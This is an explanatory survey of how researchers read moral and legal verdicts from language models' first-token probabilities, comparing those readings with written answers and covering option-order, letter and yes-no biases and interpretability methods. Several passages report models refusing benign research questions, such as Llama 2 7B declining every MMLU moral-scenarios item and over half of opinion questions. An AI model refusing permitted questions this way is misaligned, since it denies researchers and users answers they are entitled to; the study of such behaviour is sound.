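# What One-Token Answers Reveal and Miss About Moral and Legal Judgment in Language Models

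## How a judgment is read from one token

A large language model is a program that continues text. People ask these models moral and legal questions, such as whether a lie would be wrong or whether an insurance policy covers an accident. Psychologists, computer scientists and legal scholars study the answers. Some want to know whether the models are fit to give advice. Others want to know how a model produces a judgment, and they can record and change every number inside it.

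In much of this research, the researcher asks a model something like "Is this acceptable, yes or no?" and takes the probability of the word "yes" as the model's judgment, without looking at a full answer. This method, a one-token reading, takes a judgment from the probabilities of one or a few answer words at a single position. It gives a verdict, which is the outcome (acceptable or not, covered or not) without reasons. A written answer is a reply in the model's own words with no fixed options, and a chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer.

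### From a prompt to a probability

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For a given prompt, the model computes one score for every token in that vocabulary. The score is the token's logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. If z(t) is the logit of token t, its probability is

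p(t) = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary.

Every token gets some probability, however small, and the probabilities add up to one.

To produce text, the program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that chance enters only at the draw. A researcher can therefore read the whole distribution before the draw, and the same prompt gives the same probabilities every time. The paper's experiment is a clean example of this method. The researchers gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, labelled 1 and 2, asked which was morally worse, told the models to respond with only a number, and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2".

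### Turning probabilities into a verdict

Suppose a model reads a short story about a broken promise and the question whether the act was acceptable. At the next position "yes" has probability 0.06 and "no" has 0.02. The remaining 0.92 lies on openings such as "It" or "That". Call this prompt A. On prompt B, which insists on a one-word reply, "yes" has 0.72, "no" has 0.24, and only 0.04 is left for everything else. The usual measures give these results:

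| Measure | Formula | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | p(yes) | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Difference | p(yes) − p(no) | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Renormalised share | p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Normalised difference | (p(yes) − p(no)) / (p(yes) + p(no)) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logit difference | ln p(yes) − ln p(no) | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Renormalising divides the probability of each allowed answer by the total for all allowed answers, as if no other reply were possible. This gives "yes" a 75% share on both prompts. But on prompt A, the model would most likely have begun a sentence with neither word, such as "It depends on what she had promised". The 75% there describes only the 8% of cases in which the reply opens with "yes" or "no". The share doesn't show this, so a reader also needs the probability left over for other replies.

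The logit difference carries the same information as the share, on another scale. It is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", which equals ln p(yes) − ln p(no) because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum. A difference of 0 is a tie, and 1.10 means odds of about three to one for "yes".

Logarithms are useful here because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), an investigation of competing objectives in the model Llama-2, gives the example of an intervention that raises a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability rises by less than one percentage point, but the logit has to rise by 9.22. Moral verdicts often have probabilities near these extremes. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026), "acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 in 59% of the test examples, so Shi measured every change as a logit difference.

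The log scale also has drawbacks. A logit difference can grow because "yes" rose or because "no" fell, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns, and it doesn't change when both rise equally. It also doesn't show how the answer words compare with all the other tokens, which is one reason *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice answering, looked at full-vocabulary probabilities alongside logits. The choice of scale can even change which parts of a model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that one word position in a factual recall experiment looked much more important when scored by probability than by logit difference.

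The choice of formula sometimes makes little difference. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers about insurance coverage with people's, using each of the first four formulas in the table to compute the models' answers. For GPT-4, the fit with human opinion (R², the share of variance explained) was 0.60 under all four. For the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.26.

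Few studies rely on a single pair of words. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are different tokens with the same meaning, so Purushothama and colleagues added their probabilities. Shi summed the probabilities of four positive tokens ("Acceptable" and "Yes", each with and without the capital) and of four negative ones, then took the difference of the logarithms of the two sums. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used 14 positive words such as "justified" and "right" and 14 negative ones such as "wrong" and "bad". Their main score is the plain difference between the two summed probabilities. This score shrinks toward zero when the answer words receive little probability, so they also had to adjust the prompt to make those words more likely. In the small model Llama-3.2-1B, a phrase ending in "is" put only 2 to 16% of the next-token probability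 on evaluative words. The share rose to 31 to 63% after two priming sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad.

Researchers commonly deal with the leftover 0.92 by rewording the prompt until the model opens with a verdict. Purushothama and colleagues appended the cue "Final answer is:". Wasson and colleagues instructed models to respond with only a number, and found that the two labels held between 0.984 and 0.9999 of the probability on average, depending on the model. This solves the arithmetical problem, but it is weaker evidence about the judgment, because a total near one shows that the model follows the instruction about format. A model that would have written "It depends" on prompt A may well write "yes" on prompt B. The probability on "It" has then moved to the answer words, and researchers still don't know what the full sentence would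 have been.

### Several words for one answer

Adding up synonyms addresses a problem that *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described for multiple-choice tests in general. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, not just the listed options, so different wordings of one answer take probability from each other. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with the rare form "U.S. of A.", the same model gave "Canada" the higher probability, though only the wording had changed.

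The same can happen to a verdict, because "wrong" competes for probability with "immoral", "unethical" and "bad". If 0.04 of the leftover probability on prompt A had been on a capitalised "No", counting it would have turned three-to-one odds into a tie.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral stub of the prompt, such as "the answer is:". The corrected score, called domain conditional pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises an answer's probability above its usual level. Suppose that after the stub alone "yes" has probability 0.05 and "no" has 0.01. On prompt A, the question then raises "yes" by a factor of 1.2 and "no" by a factor of 2. The corrected verdict is "no", so a defensible change of formula can reverse the verdict.

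The correction helped a lot on tests with varied, wordy options. It raised the largest GPT-3's score from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, whose answers are just yes or no, it raised that model's score only from 62.5% to 64.0%, and it lowered the score of the smallest GPT-3 tested from 58.5% to 53.5%. Ignoring the questions and always choosing the answer word that the small model found more probable after the stub would have scored 62.2%. On yes/no questions, a constant bias toward one of the two words is more of a problem than competition among synonyms. Huang (2026) observes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the verdict, the answer word and its printed position all coincide in one token in such questions.

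A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows that competition among synonyms cannot change which option wins if the total probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Prompt B passes this test, with 0.04 on unlisted strings and a gap of 0.48, while Prompt A fails it, with 0.92 on unlisted strings and a gap of 0.04. The paper also finds that putting more probability on the listed options does not reliably improve accuracy.

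### What makes the reading attractive, and what providers hide

There is still a strong case for one-token readings. One pass through the model replaces dozens of generated replies, and it gives exact probabilities. Psychologists can only estimate how likely a person is to choose an option by asking many times, whereas Wasson and colleagues got the corresponding probability for a model from a single trial. There is also no free text to interpret. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) asked for ratings from 0 to 5, read the probabilities of the six digits, and computed a mean and a variance from them. This nearly eliminated replies that the software could not parse.

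Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models because Anthropic does not show these probabilities. The other commercial systems returned only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. The researchers also ran all five models with reasoning switched off, because they could not extract token probabilities after deliberation. Their results therefore apply to the models in a mode that many users will not encounter.

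Where the probabilities are hidden, researchers estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to persuasion on moral dilemmas, sampled 20 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used first-token probabilities for every other model. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) sampled 10 replies where the probabilities could not be queried. If the true share of an answer is 0.75, the standard error is about 0.10 with 20 replies and 0.14 with 10, so a small gap between a sampled model and a directly read one may be noise. One advantage of sampling is that researchers see actual replies, including those that open with neither "yes" nor "no", and have to decide how to handle them.

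### An early method: from sentences to actions

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 28 models on 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, each with a short context and two possible actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

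The researchers wanted to measure the "action likelihood", the summed probability of all token sequences that express a choice of a given action. "A", "(A)" and "I slow down and wait for the pedestrian" all count toward the same action. This definition solves the problem of competing surface forms in principle, but nobody can list every such sequence, and several providers hid the probabilities. The researchers therefore sampled ten replies per question form for the high-ambiguity scenarios and five for the others. Rules then assigned each reply to an action by looking first for an exact match, then for common variants of the answer, then for matching word stems.

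Because wording affects a model's answers, "Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs" presents every scenario in six forms. It uses three templates, each with the two actions in both orders: choose A or B, repeat the preferred option, and answer yes or no to "Do you prefer this over that?" The marginal action likelihood is an action's likelihood averaged over the six forms with equal weights.

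In the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models gave the commonsense action a high probability. In the high-ambiguity scenarios, most were uncertain, but a few, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, clearly favored one action, by roughly 80 to 20.

A model can average 0.5 by dividing its replies evenly in every form, or by always choosing the first action in three forms and always the second in the other three, which reflects format rather than doubt. To separate these cases, Scherrer and colleagues also reported consistency across forms and uncertainty within a form. Refusals can also lead to 0.5. Some models refused even after the researchers added an instruction against it; Claude v1.3 once replied, "Your question prompts me to give an unethical answer". The researchers dropped refusals and unusable replies from the count and entered 0.5 for any form that produced no valid reply. They published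 the refusal rates separately, but the likelihood alone doesn't distinguish such a form from one with evenly split replies.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still uses this method, taking 60 samples per scenario and counting "refusal" and "invalid" as separate outcomes. When rules fail to classify a reply, a second language model classifies it. Transcription means assigning a written answer to a verdict category, whether a person or a model does it.

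### Tools for looking inside the model

Interpretability research, the study of how a model's components produce its output, also relies heavily on the one-token reading. Researchers can change a model's internals and measure how much the reading shifts, a purpose for which sampled text is poorly suited.

A model processes a prompt in layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Shi studied, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. The last hidden state at the last token determines the logits. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" can depend on the word "Mocking". Llama-3.2-1B has 512 attention heads.

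Activation patching tests what information such a component carries. It usually starts from a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the few words that should change the judgment. Liga and colleagues pair the sentence about mocking the child with one about comforting the child. They run the model on the mocking sentence, replace one attention head's output with its output from the comforting sentence, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this for every head in the model.

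Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with its average, to measure how much the verdict changes. Patching a head may shift the answer even if ablating it has little effect, because other heads perform the same function.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The information may also be shallower than the probe's label suggests. Shi trained a probe to tell questions about rules from questions about consequences. It scored 100% on test items built from the same templates as the training data, but 59% on 32 newly phrased items, where a plain keyword detector scored 75%.

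In steering, the researcher takes a direction (a list of numbers as long as the hidden state), multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the hidden state while the model runs. If the logit difference then rises or falls as expected, the direction has a causal effect on the verdict.

A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers can check which features are active on moral prompts, or remove them. This method misses any part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

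To measure the effect of patching, ablation or steering, researchers compare a score before and after the intervention. Testing hundreds of heads on hundreds of prompts requires so many comparisons that generating and grading an essay for each one is mostly infeasible, but reading a logit difference is feasible.

### What a verdict leaves out

In the case of the mother who asks for help to die, a one-token answer leaves out the reason for the judgment. "No" could rest on the law, a duty not to kill, or doubt that she is thinking clearly, and those reasons would lead to different answers in other cases. The token also leaves out conditions, such as "only where it is legal, and only if she has asked repeatedly", and requests for facts, such as whether she has seen a palliative care specialist. A careful adviser might reject both listed actions and propose better pain relief, but there is no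 token for a third option like that. There is also no token for refusing to judge unless the researcher provides one.

People in comparable studies often have more answer options than models do. Purushothama and colleagues compared models' insurance judgments with those of human participants who could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between yes and no.

A share of 0.75 is the chance that the model produces one word rather than another at one position. It does not mean that the model is 75% confident the act is acceptable, or that the act is mostly acceptable. Purushothama and colleagues explicitly decline to treat token probability as confidence, and Wasson and colleagues say that treating a first-token probability as the model's preference is an assumption. There is evidence that the first token sometimes conflicts with the text that follows it.

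A one-token reading can be useful even though it is incomplete, but any result obtained this way depends on two things that the reading alone cannot establish. The first is that the number measures the judgment, meaning that it would survive a change of answer format and match what the model writes when it can answer freely. The second is that the mechanism behind the number explains the model's reasoning. The first can be true without the second. For example, a logit difference might predict every written verdict correctly while the attention heads that move it play no part in producing the written argument.

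## The first token compared with the written answer

A researcher can check a one-token reading by letting the model finish its reply and comparing the two answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with multiple-choice questions in *My Answer is C*. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer on 66.2% of opinion questions.

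### Two experiments from 2024

The experiment covered six chat models: Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Mistral-7B, and the larger Mixtral. It used 414 questions on public issues from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and exam-style questions in 57 subjects from the MMLU benchmark. The researchers took the most probable option letter as the first-token answer, then classified the full reply.

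A simple search for a letter followed by a full stop classified only 55% of the replies correctly. The researchers then labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a small language model on most of them. This model classified 99% of the remaining labelled replies correctly, so classification errors can explain very little of the mismatch between the first token and the written answer.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar comparison on four models, including Google's Gemma-7B. The table shows results on MMLU with a prompt that asked for a single letter. The Gemma row comes from *Look at the Text* and the others from the first paper.

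| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 9.0% | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2 | 50.8 |

The first-token reading made every model look weaker, though for the Mistral family the difference was under one point. Within Llama 2, the mismatch on the opinion questions fell from 66.2% for the smallest version to 13.3% for the largest.

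Part of the mismatch comes from how replies open. Many began with "Sure!" or "Based on the information provided", and in those cases the answer letters shared only the probability left over from the opening words. Llama 2's replies started with a space token, and Gemma's usually started by repeating "Answer:". *Look at the Text* also tried reading Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third. This made the readings slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers.

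Refusals also accounted for a large part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the opinion questions, either by picking the option "Refused" or by declining in its own words. But a considerable share of the mismatch was not due to refusals. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in every model except one, but didn't remove it.

Showing the model a sample of the desired format often increased the mismatch between its first token and its written answer. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it was instructed to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. A researcher who saw only the first tokens might have mistaken the effect of the sample for a strong opinion.

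### Which reading was steadier

*Look at the Text* also measured how much the first token and the written answer each changed when the researchers added typos, scrambled letters, swapped words or reordered the options. It used entropy, which is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if it splits evenly between two answers. For Llama 2 7B, reordering gave an entropy of 1.04 for the first token and 0.68 for the written answer, and typos gave 0.63 and 0.40. The written answer was also steadier for Gemma and Llama 2 13B. For Mistral-7B, both had an entropy of 0.52 under reordering, and the first token was very slightly steadier under the other changes.

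In five of the six models tested in *My Answer is C*, reordering the options changed the written answers less than the first-token answers, although the difference was negligible for the older Mistral-7B. In Mixtral, the first-token answers were steadier. Written answers had a large advantage in models whose first-token and written answers often differed, and little or none in the others.

Refusals complicate this comparison because a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in one MMLU subject, "moral scenarios". Its written answers scored zero, the best possible score, on a measure of letter bias because it never chose a letter. Llama 2's written answers are therefore probably steady partly because the model consistently refuses.

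### What newer models do

These models are now old, and the mismatch shrank as models got better at following instructions. The commercial and open models that Wasson and colleagues tested in 2026 put nearly all their probability on the requested labels. With such models, the first token usually starts the requested answer, at least when the prompt requires it to.

When a recent model isn't told to begin with its answer, its first token may contain almost no information about that answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) studied mathematical solutions, which usually open with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". On a set of school word problems, the most probable opener of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth had 0.000013. Forcing the model to start with the twentieth lowered its accuracy only from 87.69% to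 85.41%. In Gemma 4 31B, the instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on one opener, while the version without that training spread it more widely. Moral replies may open differently from mathematical solutions. But if a model has a similarly fixed way of opening moral advice, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at that position are mostly what is left over from its usual opener.

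The human-rights study from the previous section, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, compared two formats on the same scenarios. In one, models rated a rights-limiting action from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), and the researchers read the probabilities of the digits where they could. In the other, models wrote a paragraph and GPT-4.1 placed it on the same scale. The ratings and written answers agreed well for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B and poorly for Llama 3.3 70B in every language tested. Four people also judged 20 scenarios. No model's ratings differed significantly from theirs, but the written answers of nine of the eleven models did, mostly because they endorsed restrictions more often.

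The difference is striking, but the comparison covers only four people and 20 scenarios. The written scale is also noisy. Two people labelled 100 of the paragraphs and chose the same category for 56% of them, though they were within one point of each other for 95%. Because the formats used different prompts, the gap may come from asking for a paragraph rather than from reading a token.

The format can also shift results the other way. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with respondents to the World Values Survey, and found that short categorical answers showed less agreement with people than chain-of-thought prompting did. Written answers can be unreliable too. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared generated text, token logits, and the probabilities models assign to whole answer sequences.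 According to the summary in the human-rights study, small changes to the input affected all three, and the values they measured correlated only weakly with how the models behaved in scenarios involving those values.

*Survey Response Generation* (2025) suggests reading the probabilities after a fixed beginning such as "My answer is". This hides how the model would have begun on its own, as does the cue that Purushothama and colleagues appended.

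### A preference for certain letters and positions

Even when the first token is an option letter, the letter itself may have influenced the model's choice. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 20 models by moving the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. Llama-30B's accuracy was 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with them all at D. GPT-3.5-turbo was most accurate when the correct answers were at C (74.2%) and least accurate when they were at D (60.9%).

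A model that chooses A too often could be favoring the letter or the first position. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, the bias of GPT-3.5-turbo hardly changed. The bias mostly disappeared when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that the main cause was a tendency to choose particular letter tokens, and that position had a less regular effect, which varied with the model and the task. Asking GPT-3.5-turbo to reason step by step reduced the bias only a little.

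Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured the largest possible effect of order by looking for the order of options most likely to produce a right answer to each question and the one most likely to produce a wrong answer. On MMLU's professional law questions, GPT-4 scored 66.1% in the usual order, 53.4% in the orders chosen to produce wrong answers, and 78.2% in those chosen to produce right ones. An ordinary test would not produce such extreme scores, because the researchers used the correct answers to pick the orders, but the range shows how many individual answers depend on order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order determines the answer when a model is unsure between its top two or three options.

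Later evidence supports the link between order effects and uncertainty. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight model versions on 12 benchmarks, using the first-token reading. The share of questions on which reordering the options changed the answer fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). The changes were concentrated in questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Good moral dilemmas are usually close calls, so a model with stable answers to exam questions may still give unstable answers to dilemmas.

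Bias in the newest models is smaller, but it hasn't gone away:

- *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of models that check candidate answers about videos, included GPT-5.6 Sol. At the frontier it found no excess of first options, but the last option was still chosen too rarely.
- In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a Claude model chose among five randomly ordered options in crisis scenarios. The option at A received 22.1% of its 29,580 answers, where 20% would be neutral.
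- *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used questions about social bias with an "unknown" option. A single fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, yet 7.8% of the questions switched between an answer and an abstention when the order changed.

The Korean result suggests that the effects of option order may cancel out in an average over hundreds of moral questions, while the verdict on a particular case still depends on which option came first.

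### A corrected score

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction, PriDe, which divides the observed probability of each letter by the model's general preference for that letter:

corrected p(option) ∝ observed p(letter) / prior p(letter).

Suppose a researcher asks about a broken promise in both possible orders, with these invented results:

| | "Acceptable" at A | "Acceptable" at B |
|---|---|---|
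| Observed p(A) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Observed p(B) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Uncorrected verdict | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Corrected share for "acceptable" | 0.555 | 0.555 |

The model picks A in both orders, so its verdict reverses when the options are swapped. To estimate the prior for each letter, PriDe averages the logarithms of that letter's probability over the two orders. This gives √(0.70 × 0.60) = 0.648 for A and √(0.30 × 0.40) = 0.346 for B, or 0.652 and 0.348 after rescaling to sum to one. Dividing the first order's probabilities by these priors gives 0.70 / 0.652 = 1.07 for "acceptable" and 0.30 / 0.348 = 0.86 for "not acceptable". The corrected share for "acceptable" is therefore 0.555, which is close to a tie, compared with 0.70 before the correction. The second order gives the same corrected share.

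PriDe estimates the prior from a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applies it to the rest, but an average prior can't fix every question. Ok and colleagues found that with this kind of correction, almost as many answers still change when the options are reordered, though the changing answers lean less toward particular letters. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the changes, partly by settling questions on the same wrong option. With a moral dilemma, there may be no answer key for detecting such errors.

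Reordering the options also does not stop their wording from revealing the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested whether models could answer legal multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Placing the correct option in each of the four positions changed the estimated success rates by at most 0.022.

### How a model turns a choice into a letter

A model that answers "A" must choose an option and then find its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* used a task in which the first step is trivial. The model is told that corn is yellow, then asked to pick corn's color from four lettered options. Every model in the study could write "yellow" without error when there were no options, so any mistakes on the lettered version came from linking the answer to its letter, which researchers call symbol binding.

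The researchers then applied activation patching to two versions of the same question, one with the correct color at A and one with it at B. They copied the last token's hidden state from one version to the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state at any layer before 24 did not change the answer. Copying it at layer 24 switched the letter, and a single attention head caused the switch. A few heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then raised the chosen letter above the others. The feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token position separately, raised all four letters about equally.

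With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate states first favored A, B, C or D, even though those letters weren't in the prompt. They switched to the printed labels only at layer 29, which was also decisive when the researchers replaced letters with numbers. The researchers tentatively suggest that layer 24 carries the position of the chosen option and layer 29 supplies the symbol printed there.

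Because both prompts contain the same fact about corn, this experiment can't show where the model works out the color. It identifies the layers that handle the later steps, locating the option and producing its letter. The same layers handled these steps on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, even though the model's accuracy differed widely across the three tasks. Working out an answer and picking its letter also develop separately during training. The base version of Olmo went from near chance to near 100% on the color task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while it still did poorly on the harder tests.

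Suppose a researcher compares a cruel act with a kind one, offers "A. acceptable" and "B. unacceptable", and finds an attention head that switches the answer. The head may carry the moral verdict, or only the position of the chosen option, which the model would also need for a question unrelated to morality. Swapping the two options would help distinguish these explanations. If the head still pushes toward A when A means "unacceptable", its effect depends on the answer format rather than the verdict. In yes/no questions, the answer word and its position in the prompt can have similar effects.

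### The moral scenarios task

Each of the 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios task describes two acts, such as wearing a fake mustache to a costume party and watering a neighbor's lawn for pay. The model has to decide whether each act is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. The four options are "Wrong, Wrong", "Wrong, Not wrong", "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong".

The benchmark includes only scenarios on which people largely agreed. Even so, in 2023 it was the MMLU task with the third-lowest accuracy among open models, and Llama 2 13B did no better than chance. These results could easily be misread as showing that the models lacked basic moral knowledge.

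Accuracy was 37% better when each act was a separate question with the options "No" and "Yes". This change reduced the number of acts per question and also simplified the answer options. A further test kept both acts in one question but replaced the combined options with short, plain statements about each act. GPT-3.5 Turbo then did as well as it had on separate acts, so its whole deficit came from the answer format. Vicuna-13B regained 63% of its lost accuracy. When the models judged each act first and then chose a combined option, accuracy fell again, but only slightly.

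This last comparison used only two models and a small sample, and the problem seems to disappear with GPT-4. But the format also changed which models scored best. Among models with 13 billion parameters, scores on the original task had a slight negative correlation with scores on separate acts. Firefly-ziya-13B scored below chance on the original task, but on separate acts it narrowly beat the model of its size that had scored highest on the original.

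### What direct probabilities can reveal

Written answers can also fail to show what a model has learned. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways to test a model's knowledge of English. The direct way is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The other is to quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model may have learned the grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

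Hu and Levy tested six models on word prediction, plausibility (an archer is more likely to release an arrow than an interview) and grammar. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than prompting. The more a prompt differed from plain continuation, the less its results agreed with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does in a given situation), since a model that fails a prompt may still have the knowledge being tested.

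The same argument applies to ethics. Developers train models to decline sensitive questions and to sound balanced, so a polite refusal may reflect that training more than what the model has learned. Llama 2 7B wrote no verdict on any of the moral scenarios, but its first-token probabilities still ranked the options. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites a related finding that, on health questions, token probabilities were more accurate than the probabilities models stated in their answers, especially for smaller models.

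However, Hu and Levy's results don't support the usual way of reading a moral judgment from one token. In one of their grammar tests, they ask the model whether a sentence is good English and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They count this as prompting, even though they measure token probabilities. The moral question "Is this acceptable, yes or no?" has the same form, so it counts as prompting too. The MMLU results above don't contradict Hu and Levy's, since the first letter and the written answer were both replies to a prompt.

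The direct method works when the question is about how likely a piece of text is, such as which word comes next, which of two sentences is grammatical, or which event is more plausible. A sentence's probability doesn't measure moral wrongness, because a sentence about a theft can be more probable than one about returning the money. The nearest moral equivalent is an unfinished sentence like the one Liga and colleagues used, "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". The probability of "wrong" there is good evidence of which judgments the model has learned to predict in text, but much weaker evidence of how it would answer someone who asks for advice. Hu and Levy recommend prompting when the reply is open-ended or the question is hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, and both are true of most requests for moral advice.

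## The yes-no bias in answers to moral dilemmas

Researchers can ask a yes/no question about a dilemma in two directions. For example, they might ask whether a doctor should give a patient a drug, or whether the doctor should withhold it. The options are the same, so a "yes" to one question should go with a "no" to the other. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was asked, so the models' advice depended on the wording.

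### Advice that changes with the question

In the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung and colleagues asked models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 either to advise people on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a study participant would. The first study compared the models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. In the other dilemmas, which set the good and bad consequences of an act against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favor doing nothing.

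The omission bias is hard to interpret when every question asks whether to act. "No" then always means doing nothing, so a preference for inaction produces the same answers as a preference for the word "no". Reversing the question so that "no" means acting separates the two preferences. In a second, preregistered study with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" even when the physical action stayed the same.

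The human participants did not share this second bias. If the bias came from slight differences in meaning between the two versions of a question, people's answers should have shifted too. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the patterns held across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

A one-token reading of a single question has the same problem. If the model assigns "no" a probability of 0.8 after "Should the doctor give the drug?", it may be against giving the drug, or it may answer "no" to most questions of this kind.

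### Is the pull really toward "no"?

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, an effect called acquiescence bias and estimated at about 10%. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this bias with nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. The tasks included judging whether a contract clause was valid and whether a sentence was a definition.

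Braun asked every question in five ways. The neutral version offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The others asked for a "yes" or "no" to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?". In English, switching from the neutral version to the plain yes/no question increased the number of answers for the second option ("Void" in this example, or its equivalent "no") by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. Braun concluded that the models favored the word "no" in English, whether it expressed agreement or disagreement.

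The evidence from the "disagree" question is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Braun compares the number of "no" replies to that question with the number of "Void"-type replies in the neutral version. But "no, I don't disagree" means that the clause is valid, so the "no" replies should be compared with the "Valid"-type replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave 2,915 "Valid"-type replies in the neutral version but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times, far fewer than those replies implied.

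A model that treats the "agree" and "disagree" questions as opposites answers "yes" to exactly one of them for each text, so its "yes" answers across the 3,394 English texts should total 3,394.

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
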